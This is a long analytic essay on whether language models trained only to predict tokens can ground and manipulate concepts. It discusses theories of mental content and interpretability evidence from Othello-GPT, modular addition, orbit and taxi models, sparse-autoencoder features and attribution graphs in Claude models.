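"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding can solve the problem. A stored image of a football, for example, is another representation, and something has to connect it to footballs. For the same reason, the paper holds that neither images nor a robot body is necessary or sufficient for grounding. A model trained on pictures may represent only patterns of pixels unless its training gives its states the right functions.

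A state has referential grounding only if it carries information about something in the world and was selected for carrying that information. The causal link to the world can be indirect. Coelho Mollo and Millière think models easily meet the first condition, because they learn from text written by people who deal with the world. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it.

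The second condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a model's proximate function is to predict the next token, and that success at this is purely linguistic. But a model may also have ultimate functions, such as describing the world accurately, which it fulfils by predicting tokens.

Their clearest case comes from post-training. Suppose judges rank pairs of replies by truth alone, and training then makes the more truthful replies more probable. Internal states that carry information about the world would persist because they helped the model write true replies. The model may still make mistakes, since a state can sometimes fail to perform its function.

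Coelho Mollo and Millière make a much weaker claim about next-token training alone than about post-training. They think next-token training can give a model's internal states world-involving functions, but presumably only in limited domains. Their main example is Othello-GPT, in which tracking the position on the board helps to predict legal moves. After the paper was published in 2026, they still made this argument "more tentatively" than the one from post-training. They also suggest that a model may form a temporary objective from examples in its prompt, and that this objective could concern things outside language.

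The board game is an unusually favourable case because the rules and the list of moves together determine the position. No amount of text guarantees the true date of a bridge's opening. The example therefore shows how predicting tokens can favour tracking something other than tokens, but not that it favours tracking facts about which the text may be wrong.

Cojocariu also objects to the argument from post-training, because a frog succeeds by eating, whereas a model succeeds by producing language that people approve of. The model's connection to the world therefore comes from the people who judge it. If they all share a false belief, training will reward the model for repeating it. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* similarly concludes that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs.

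Coelho Mollo and Millière would answer that dependence on people explains how a model's states come to be about the world, and is no reason to deny that they are. The uranium example supports their view of indirect causes, but it doesn't establish that training selects for truth over agreement with the judges. Where the judges reliably check the facts, truth and agreement usually coincide, so, as with the frog, it is unclear which one is being selected for.

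Cojocariu's own theory is more demanding. It requires an organism to achieve grounding by encountering the world before it has any language, as a cat does when it tracks a mouse. This would exclude every text-only model, whatever its training objective, so it doesn't specifically support the argument from training.

Even if a model's states have content, that content may not match human concepts. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states may track features of the world that people don't distinguish, because its training history is so unfamiliar.

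### Play-Doh and WD-40

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that further selection can change a thing's function. One of their two examples is Play-Doh, which was first sold as a wallpaper cleaner. When children began playing with it, the manufacturer started selling it as a toy, added colours and made moulds for it. Because the manufacturer adapted the product to its new use, it really became a toy.

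WD-40 was designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it to loosen or lubricate things, but Grzankowski and colleagues find no good evidence that the company has changed the basic formula to improve it for those uses. They conclude that it is still just a water displacer that happens to lubricate well. A new use doesn't change a thing's function unless it also guides further development.

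Chatbots resemble Play-Doh because developers adjust them for a new use, answering questions and giving advice. A base model has had no such further training, so prompting it to answer questions is a new use of an unchanged product, as with WD-40. The argument therefore suggests that the function of a pure base model as a whole is still to predict tokens.

But a part can have a different function from the whole. A clock's spring is for driving the gears, even though the clock is for telling the time. Similarly, a base model could be for predicting tokens while some of its internal states are for tracking bridges, because they help it predict by tracking bridges. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss what a model does as a product, and their examples don't establish what its parts are for.

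### If history does not fix content

Teleosemantics makes training unusually important. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with a "swamp LLM", an untrained network whose random starting values happen to match a trained model's parameters. It would produce the same outputs by the same computations, but they hold that its states would be about nothing because those states lack a suitable history. *Making AI Intelligible* calls the parallel result for a creature without a history of selection arguably bad. Anyone who finds such results unacceptable has a reason to prefer another theory.

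Goldstein and Levinstein survey several theories of what makes a state represent something. On informational theories, a state represents something partly by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. A state that makes it more probable that a text concerns a particular bridge carries information about that bridge, regardless of what produced the state. But it also carries information about words, so these theories need a way to determine whether it represents the bridge or the words.

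On causal theories, what a state is about depends on what causes it. Fodor proposed that the concept *zebra* represents zebras, even though a painted mule can also trigger it, because painted mules trigger it only because zebras do. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that cats cause people to write about cats, and this text causes states in a model, so a causal chain links cats to those states. A sceptic could refuse to count chains that pass through text. That objection is to the model's input, and would still apply if developers had trained the model on the same text for a different task.

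On structural theories, states represent things by being related to each other in a similar way to those things, as marks on a map are arranged like the places they represent. Goldstein and Levinstein note that this may not single out what a state is about, since different sets of things can have the same structure. For example, moving every colour on a colour wheel round by a quarter turn leaves the distances between colours unchanged. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, holds that a system must exploit a representation in a way that explains its success at a task. If the only task is predicting text, a sceptic may say that the model exploits the structure only to represent text. The training task could then still affect what the states are about, because it would define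 success.

Grindrod (2024) separates the meaning of a model's words from the content of its internal states. He applies Millikan's theory and Gareth Evans's account of naming to language itself, and argues that a model's outputs may be meaningful even if the model has no mental states that are about anything. He is replying to people who call the outputs meaningless, and his argument leaves open whether the model manipulates concepts.

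The theories have different consequences for the argument from training:

| Theory | What determines what a state is about | Consequence for the argument from training |
|---|---|---|
| Teleosemantics | What selection or learning gave it the function of tracking | Training matters, but the argument needs a rule that favours words over things |
| Informational | What it carries information about | The objective alone does not limit content to tokens |
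| Causal | What causes it in the right way | Indirect causes may connect it to things; excluding them would be an objection to text as input |
| Structural | What shares its pattern of relations, usually with a requirement about use | The objective matters only if it limits what the system can use the pattern for |
| Conceptual role | Its place in a web of inferences | The inferences decide the matter, whatever training produced them |

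Teleosemantics gives the sceptic the best chance, but even it would support only a conclusion about what the model's states represent, not about what the model can do with them. Wu (2026) observes in *Map Users and Mapmakers* that inferring a present capacity from a historical function requires a further premise. A damaged heart still has the function of pumping even if it can no longer pump. Similarly, a state could have the function of tracking a bridge even if the model can't draw any inferences about bridges.

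Conversely, a model could pass the tests for tracking, causal use and recombination even if its states were only about patterns in text. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding, and Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that grounding is probably not enough for understanding. A sceptic who showed that a model's states don't refer to the world would therefore still have to test what the model can do.

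## Evidence from small models trained only to predict

Experiments can test what a model does with its internal states, whatever those states are about. Commercial chatbots are poor subjects for these tests because they have had post-training, and because no one can write down the process that produced their training text or check which combinations of ideas it contained. Researchers therefore also train small networks from scratch, only on prediction, using sequences from a source they fully control, such as a board game or a simulated planet. They know the source's true state at every step, so they can compare it with what they find inside the network.

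### Othello-GPT

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. For example, if Black opens with F4, White's disc on E4 turns black, and White can then play only D3, F3 or F5. A written list of moves gives only the squares where new discs go, not which discs change colour.

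In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board. The games consisted of random legal moves, so the model could learn which moves were legal but not strategy.

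On new games, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that excluded every game opening with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This copy's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

They then trained a probe for each square to read from the network's internal vectors whether the square was black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. On an untrained network of the same design, the error was about 26 per cent.

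An accurate probe does not show that the network uses a representation of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the vectors might hold only the list of moves, and that a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello from its own training and compute the board from the moves. This is less likely given the probe's poor result on the untrained network, whose vectors also carry information about the moves. The probe might also find information about the board that the network never uses.

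Li and colleagues addressed both worries by altering the network's vectors until the probe gave a different colour for one square, then letting the network finish its computation. Suppose a game opens with F4 and the edit turns E4 back to white. On the edited board, White could no longer play F3, but could play C4, E6 and G4, which were illegal before. If the network uses the board state, its predictions should change to match the edited board, even though it received the same list of moves.

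They made 1,000 edits that produced positions a legal game could reach and 1,000 that produced positions no legal game could reach. (The E4 example is one of the impossible positions, because F4 always flips that disc.) They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both wrong moves and missing ones. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors for possible positions and 0.06 for impossible ones. The unedited predictions would have averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors.

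The impossible positions are the most relevant evidence on whether the network manipulates concepts. Its training data had included each square in each state, but never in those combinations, and it still predicted the moves that the rules allow. This result shows a form of recombination as well as causal use.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The first probes were small neural networks. When Li and colleagues tried linear probes, which only take weighted sums, the error never fell below 20 per cent. The model seemed to store the board in some complicated form.

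Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the difficulty with linear probes came from the labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and the same rule applies to each. The next move depends on whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, which changes every turn even when the disc's colour doesn't. Linear probes worked almost perfectly once the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty".

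| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Small neural network | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

This made editing much simpler. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the network's vectors. The edited network made an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Adding the "empty" direction, which in effect removes a disc, left an average of 0.02 errors.

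*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes work even on a network with a single layer, and confirmed that "mine" and "yours" are better labels than "black" and "white". Black and white are natural categories for someone watching the game, but they are of little use for predicting both sides' moves. A failed probe may therefore show only that the researcher looked for the wrong category.

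Nanda and colleagues also found signs that the network uses more than the board state to predict moves. From about the middle of the game, it often predicted all the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. With few empty squares left, cruder clues may be enough to find the legal moves. Editing the board state inside the network still changed its predictions in these late positions, so it seems to use the board state alongside some shortcuts.

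### A bag of local rules

A person would find the board position by replaying the game move by move. A transformer with eight layers can't do this for a game of 60 moves, because each layer is only one round of computation. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report by researchers in Nanda's training programme, examines how the transformer finds the position instead.

The Othello model learned many separate rules, each about a small part of the board. One rule is roughly that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is often right, and later layers usually correct it when it is wrong. Some neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which is useful because corner moves can't be legal early in the game.

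The network also works out the legal moves from the board piecemeal. The researchers counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. Single neurons in three of the layers matched 75 per cent of these patterns almost perfectly. Their best guess was that the network had no compact algorithm, although they couldn't rule one out. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) has since automated the search for such neurons by fitting small decision trees that predict a neuron's activity from the state of the board.

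Some readers think this makes the original result less impressive, but commenters on the 2024 report objected that any fast parallel computation looks like a collection of local checks. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also checks one square after another, and if a machine ran all the checks at once, you couldn't see the algorithm in any one of them. They suggested asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules.

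The objection is fair about legality, since a transformer has to check every square somehow. It is less convincing about the rules that work out who owns a disc, because those rules are sometimes false. But the dispute is about how the network computes the board state, so it does not change the results of the edits. A person's concept of a cat may also depend on many fallible cues. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that Othello-GPT has learned a hidden model of the rules as well as of the board. The evidence for a model of the board is stronger, because researchers have found the board state in one readable form and the rules only in scattered pieces.

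### Seven more networks

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeats the Othello training with seven kinds of language model, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral. After training on all the random games, each model's top choice of move was illegal less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When asked for two moves in a row, the models were wrong in about 3 to 6 per cent of cases. Earlier training on ordinary language usually didn't help and often made the results worse.

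Yuan and Søgaard looked for a mapping that lines up the internal vectors of one model with those of another, rather than using probes. After the mapping, the similarity scores ranged from 69 to 97 per cent, where 100 would mean that the vectors pointed in the same direction. They regard this as stronger evidence that the models represent the board than the earlier studies provided.

That interpretation seems too generous. Two networks could have similar vectors because both track the board, or because both track which moves appeared and when. Yuan and Søgaard also compared versions trained on only 20,000 games, and on the random games those versions still chose an illegal move between 24 and 38 per cent of the time, so high similarity doesn't require an accurate grasp of the game. Their results show that learning the legal moves doesn't depend on one particular network design, but the edits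 are better evidence that the networks use a representation of the board to predict moves.

### Models trained on programs

Computer programs are closer to language than lists of moves are, and they have exact meanings. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a transformer on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each program came after examples of the grid before and after the program ran. The training text never included the states in between, such as the robot's position and direction after the third command.

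A probe could nevertheless read these intermediate states from the model's vectors, with increasing accuracy as the model's training went on. But the model might have stored only the commands, and the probe might have learned to carry them out.

To check whether the probes, rather than the model, were interpreting the programs, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean. For example, "move" might now mean "turn left". The same program then takes the robot through different states, and they trained new probes to read those states from the same vectors. If the probes were doing the interpreting, they should have learned the new meanings about as easily as the old ones, since the program text was the same. They did markedly worse, so the vectors must contain something specific to the commands' original meanings.

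This control tests whether the probe is computing the answer itself, and does so more directly than a comparison with an untrained network. However, it changes the language and not the model's computation, so it shows that the model tracks the information the probe finds, but not that the model uses it to make predictions. The edits to Othello-GPT did test whether the network uses such information.

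### Adding on a clock

In these studies, researchers found a state inside the network but worked out only parts of the network's method. Nanda and a different group of co-authors worked out the method itself for the network that switched from memorising modular sums to a general procedure. The network received two whole numbers below 113 and had to predict their sum, starting again from 0 after 112. There are 12,769 possible pairs (113 × 113), and Wu reports that they trained the network on 30 per cent of them, leaving out about 8,900.

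Counting can't produce the right answers for those pairs, because a pair that never occurred has no count. Using counts for just one of the two numbers doesn't help either, since every sum is about equally likely given only one number.

Grokking is a delayed switch from memorising to using a general method. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the network usually becomes simpler inside when this happens, by measures such as the length of the shortest description of it. A network that was only accumulating statistics should become more complicated.

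The procedure turns numbers into angles. An ordinary clock face shows how it works, with 9 + 5 = 2 as the sum. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine:

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 270° | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 150° | −0.87 | 0.50 |

It then combines them by the school formulas for adding angles:

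cosine of the sum = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.50 = 0.50

sine of the sum = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.50 = 0.87

These values belong to an angle of 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the difference between the candidate's angle and 60 degrees. The score is 1 for 2 o'clock and 0.87 for 1 and 3 o'clock.

That margin is narrow, and with 113 numbers on the clock the neighbours would score 0.998. So the network does the same calculation on several clocks at once, each with a different angle per step. On a second clock with steps of 150 degrees, the right answer, 2, again scores 1, but its neighbours score −0.87. Adding the scores from both clocks gives the right answer a total of 2, its neighbours 0, and any other number at most 1.

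The researchers deleted selected parts of the computation, and the effects on the answers confirmed that the network relies on this procedure. The network clearly meets the test of recombination, because it has one representation of 9 that it can combine with any other number, including those it never saw next to 9.

Unlike ordinary language modelling, the experiment scored the network only on the answer, not on every token. Training also penalised large weights, which favours compact solutions, so prediction doesn't fully explain the switch. Developers of large models often use a similar penalty, but text seldom follows a rule this simple.

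### A street map that doesn't fit together

A model can also predict accurately with a much less orderly representation of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models could give directions between places that hadn't appeared together in training, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from these directions contained streets that couldn't exist.

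One of their tests uses pairs of routes that reach the same junction on the way to the same destination. The same onward routes are open in both cases, so a model with a single consistent map should accept the same continuations after either route. A model trained on random journeys scored 100 per cent when the test covered only the next turn, but 50 per cent when it also covered longer continuations.

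So a model can treat two situations alike when predicting the next token and still treat them differently further on, a fault that counting valid next turns does not detect. The theory of ideal prediction suggests that a perfect predictor would not do this, but these models were evidently not perfect over whole journeys.

The same tests gave different results for two versions of Othello-GPT that had the same design and training objective. The version trained on random games passed, and its predictions stayed nearly perfect when the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. A version that Li and colleagues had trained on about 140,000 games between expert players failed immediately. Experts avoid most legal moves, so much of how the board can change never appears in their games, and a network can predict those games fairly well without learning it.

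### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the two bodies' masses and the distance between them, and his law also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law.

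The data consisted of ten million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 intervals to turn positions into tokens. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position with an R² above 0.9999.

They then trained it further on a small number of examples to give the force on each planet. If it had already been using Newtonian forces to predict the orbits, a few examples should have been enough. Its answers were poor. The researchers also searched for the formula that best described its answers, and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. Newton's law is

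force ∝ m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. For one of the samples, the best formula was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 × m₁, which leaves out the distance altogether. When they gave a simpler learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relied on piecemeal rules that don't carry over to new tasks. Their result shows that a model can predict a process well without learning the law behind it. The network may still have learned something of general use, since Kepler's ellipses also predict orbits without involving forces.

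Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the force was missing. The first cause they give is tokenization. The transformer starts with unrelated vectors for neighbouring intervals, so it has to learn that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, a linear probe recovered the order of the intervals only roughly (R² = 0.86), and a network can't compute a force that depends on distance without representing distances accurately.

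Liu and colleagues therefore gave their transformers the coordinates as plain numbers, and added some noise during training so that small errors didn't build up. Whether the force appeared then depended on how many past positions the network could see:

| Past positions available | How well a probe reads the force (R²) | How well a probe reads the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
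| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long history, the network could fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it. Two positions were too few to fit an ellipse, and computing the Newtonian force worked better. When both methods were available, the ellipse gave more accurate long-range predictions, so training did not favor computing the force.

This reply is useful but limited. The repaired networks predict numbers, not tokens, so they don't support the claim for next-token prediction itself. The evidence comes from probes, with no edits to test whether the networks use the quantities they encode. The sun's pull also had the same strength in every orbit, so the force depended only on the planet's position and the networks never had to learn the role of mass. Still, the comparison is relevant to the argument from training, because the probes found different quantities in the networks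 in the two rows of the table even though the training objective was the same.

### Enough of the board

Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to networks trained on Othello. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks further on a few labelled games. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. If a network relies on the board when it learns something new, it should give the same label to games that lead to the same board, and often different labels to games that lead to different boards.

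The transformer gave matching labels to games with the same board about 70 per cent of the time, no better than an untrained network. It also gave matching labels to different boards more often than the untrained network did, especially when those boards allowed the same next moves. The researchers then trained another kind of network to reconstruct the whole board. Its reconstructions were often wrong, but they often allowed the same legal moves as the true board, so the network had recovered "enough of" the board for its original task.

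This result is compatible with the probes' accuracy of over 99 per cent on each square, because the two methods measure different things. A probe can detect information however weakly the network represents it, while further training on a few examples tends to build on whatever the network represents most strongly. In a network trained to predict legal moves, that is likely to be the set of legal moves.

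The edits still show that the board state affects the predictions, but this result weakens the case that the network has a *concept* of the board in a demanding sense. A concept in that sense should be available for more than one purpose. Someone who understands an Othello position, for example, can also say who has more discs. Othello-GPT can reuse its board state across millions of games, including impossible positions, but the board state doesn't transfer readily to new questions about them.

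### What one positive case refutes

If the argument from training is that learning to predict the next token rules out manipulating concepts, a single exception refutes it. The modular addition network represents each number and combines these representations correctly for pairs it has never seen. Othello-GPT represents the state of the board, and changing that representation changes its predictions as the rules require. Both networks learned this from prediction, and neither fits the claim that such training teaches a model only counts of which tokens follow which.

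On some theories, numbers on a clock and squares on a board may be too simple to be concepts, but that is an objection to the examples rather than to the training objective. A sceptic can also limit the claim to models of ordinary language, which is harder to model because no complete set of rules produces it and much of the text is wrong or ambiguous. But this narrower claim would have to be supported by facts about language and the models trained on it.

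These experiments do not refute the claim about content, because a computer program generated the random Othello games and there was never a physical board for the network's states to refer to.

The taxi and orbit studies refute a different generalisation, that accurate next-token prediction always produces a coherent model of what underlies the data. The expert games suggest that whether it does depends a great deal on the range of the training data.

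### Using a map and making one

The entrepreneur and AI researcher Andrew Ng took the Othello work as evidence that language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. Wu accepts this within the domain of the experiment, but distinguishes the ability to use a representation from the ability to acquire a new one.

Wu's example is a pair of systems with the same map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. Both can find the shortest path between any two places, including paths the mapmaker never considered. Both then receive reports about a different set of connections among the six places, showing which of the 15 possible connections exist. One system draws a new map from the reports, while the other keeps its old one. Questions about the original map could not have revealed this difference, because both systems would have answered them identically.

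Othello-GPT can use an internal map of the board. Training produced that map from lists of moves by adjusting the network's weights, a procedure the finished network no longer has. Editing the map doesn't test whether the network could work out the rules of another game from examples in its input. Similarly, the modular addition network has a general method for one operation, but there is no evidence that it could identify a different operation from a few examples.

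This limits what the experiments establish but does not invalidate their results, because a system can manipulate one concept without being able to acquire others. Wu similarly argues that most people learned their concepts from others and can reason well with them without being able to repeat the discoveries behind them.

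## Evidence from inside large language models

Researchers could find and edit the board state inside Othello-GPT because they knew to look for one. A model trained on web pages might have states for the Golden Gate Bridge, for sarcasm, or for some pattern that no human language has a word for, and researchers cannot list them all beforehand. A probe finds only what its maker thought to look for, so work on large models needs methods for finding states that nobody has specified in advance.

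### How researchers find features

Individual neurons are a poor place to look for concepts, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A layer has far fewer neurons than there are useful features to distinguish, so the model represents each feature as its own direction in the layer's activations, and these directions overlap slightly. The overlap makes features interfere with one another, but this does little harm because any one passage involves only a few of them.

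A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo this packing. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained several on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models at the time. The autoencoder takes an activation vector x from the model and approximates it as a sum of learned directions:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is a number, never negative, for how active that feature is on the current token. If every direction has length 1, training lowers

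loss = (distance between x and x̂)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term rewards accuracy. The second charges for activity at a rate λ, which pushes most of the f's to zero.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the autoencoder has three directions spaced evenly around a circle: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The vector (2, 0) equals 2d₁, but it also equals 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃. The total activity is 2 in the first sum and 5 in the second, so the autoencoder uses the first and attributes the vector to a single feature. This is correct only if the model uses few features at a time, which the method assumes.

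Templeton and colleagues took their vectors from the model's middle layer. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, but roughly 65 per cent of these were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving around 12 million. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together these accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the vectors, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. Claude 3 Sonnet was not a base model, though Templeton and colleagues say their method also works on the base model.

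### A feature for one bridge

The best-known feature the researchers found is for the Golden Gate Bridge. They labelled it by reading the passages on which it was most active, then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well about 1,000 passages matched the label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Passages on which the feature was strongly active matched well. The feature was also weakly active for other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. A separate feature responded to tourist attractions in general, from the Eiffel Tower to the Sistine Chapel, so the model distinguishes this bridge from famous sights in general.

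It is harder to check whether the feature responds *whenever* a text is about the bridge, because nobody has an unbiased sample of such texts. As a basic test, Templeton and colleagues used the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, with any English in brackets removed. The bridge feature had the highest average activity of any feature in every language tested. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

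This is good evidence that the feature tracks the Golden Gate Bridge across different wordings. To test whether the feature also causally affects the output, Templeton and colleagues fixed it at ten times its normal maximum. The model then said that it *was* the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore steers the output towards that particular bridge, and not towards bridges or California in general.

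However, ten times the maximum is far outside the model's normal range. A direction might dominate the output at that strength but contribute little at its usual one. A better test is to remove or replace a state that the model has activated by itself.

One of the other features in *Scaling Monosemanticity* comes closer to passing such a test. It is active when code contains an error: a variable misspelt "rihgt" in Python, C or Scheme, a division by zero, or a string where a function needs a number. It ignores the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers forced the feature strongly negative on a faulty program for adding 1 and 2, the model predicted the output 3, as if the fault were not there. When they amplified it on correct code, the model made up an error message. The second experiment could be a matter of brute force, but the first removes a response that the model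 had produced for itself. (It still required an unnatural strength, minus five times the maximum.)

Another feature is active on the names of functions that add numbers. It is active on "bar" in a program that defines "bar" as addition, but not in one that defines it as multiplication. If "bar" only calls a second function, "foo", the feature is active when "foo" adds. The name "bar" is the same in all these programs, so the feature depends on what the function does, not on the word or its usual neighbours.

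### Tidy features and doubtful labels

A list of well-matched passages is weaker evidence than it looks, because autoencoders can find tidy features even in untrained networks. Beckmann and Queloz, citing Heap and colleagues (2025), say one of the method's known failings is that it can capture mere statistical artefacts. For example, a network with random weights still turns each occurrence of "bridge" into the same vector at the first step. An autoencoder can detect that regularity and produce a "bridge" feature that reflects the input text and nothing the network learned.

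This objection defeats any argument that relies only on how neat the features look. It is weaker against the bridge feature. The English and Chinese names of the bridge share no tokens, so nothing in a random network would make their vectors similar. Amplifying a direction in such a network also could not make it write about the bridge, because it writes only gibberish. But these replies apply only to features that someone has tested in these ways. Templeton and colleagues chose their showcase features for having straightforward interpretations and say that these features are not representative.

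The labels are another weak point, since a researcher or another model supplies them. Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), notes that just under half of the units in Claude 3 Sonnet's autoencoder seemed interpretable, and that Claude did the interpreting. He recommends "feature" as the neutral word, because only some features may be concepts. Templeton and colleagues labelled one feature "transit infrastructure" because it responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. It also responds weakly to instructions about which through-holes to use for mechanical parts. Perhaps the model has a broader notion of passing through something, for which "transit infrastructure" is the nearest English phrase.

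Researchers can test a feature's label by choosing it first, then changing the feature and checking whether the model's output changes as the label implies. Passing this test is some reason to trust the label. Researchers have tested few of the millions of features this way.

The newest work applies the approach to more abstract subjects. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) investigated why models sometimes appear to react emotionally. They found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also not a base model. According to Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits, so it may be natural for them to develop mechanisms that emulate parts of human psychology.

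A model trained only to predict text would also have some use for a concept of anger, because an angry character's next words differ from a calm one's. It could have that concept without being angry, just as a novelist can write an angry character while calm. *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary from Stanford's Luo Lab, calls it debatable whether such computations in a model can teach us anything about those in brains.

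### From Dallas to Austin

A feature is at most evidence that the model has a concept. To see whether the model *manipulates* that concept, one has to trace the feature through a computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that had also been post-trained.

Their method, introduced in a companion paper called *Circuit Tracing*, begins with a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for the conventional neural networks inside Claude's layers. For each prompt, the replacement model uses Claude's own attention patterns and adds a correction term wherever its vectors differ from Claude's. The researchers can then calculate how much each active feature adds to later features and to the output. They discard the small contributions, group similar features and draw what remains as a diagram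 called an attribution graph.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it gives only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues test this hypothesis by suppressing or activating the corresponding features in Claude itself. They label and group the features before they see the results.

When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph has a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". This suggests that the model was not just recalling a similar sentence it had memorised. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" ones and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing the features that prepare the model to name a capital led it to answer with something other than a capital.

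In the most informative test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

Neither "Texas" nor "California" occurs in the Dallas prompt, so the model is using a representation of something the text hasn't named. This is a language model's counterpart to thinking about a thing without encountering it. The later steps also work when one state is substituted for another, as they should if "capital of" is a separate operation. However, some swaps required a stronger intervention, and in these cases the inserted features were for something other than a US state.

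The graph also contains a shortcut that doesn't go through Texas, so the two-step inference is only one contributor to the answer. Nobody can say whether the combination of Dallas with "capital" was new to the model, because the training text is too large and too secret to check. Othello-GPT's impossible boards remain clearer evidence of recombination.

Arithmetic in Claude 3.5 Haiku gives better evidence that the model reuses a representation in unexpected contexts. When the model adds 36 and 59, one feature responds to the combination of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, whose sum ends in 5. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. In one reference, to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of publication. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36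 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The reference doesn't mention addition, and a list of common word sequences wouldn't explain why the wrong year ends in 8, as the sum of two numbers ending in 9 does.

### The same meaning in several languages

If models handled only words, we would expect them to have separate machinery for each language. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They graphed the model's computation for each prompt and identified 27 features in the parts that looked independent of language. Of these, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs, so the prompts shared fewer influential features than active ones.

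They then treated the request as having three parts and replaced one at a time:

| Part replaced | Parts left alone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Opposite of" becomes "same as" | "Small", the language | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| "Small" becomes "hot" | "Opposite of", the language | An opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| The language | "Opposite of", "small" | The same answer in the new language |

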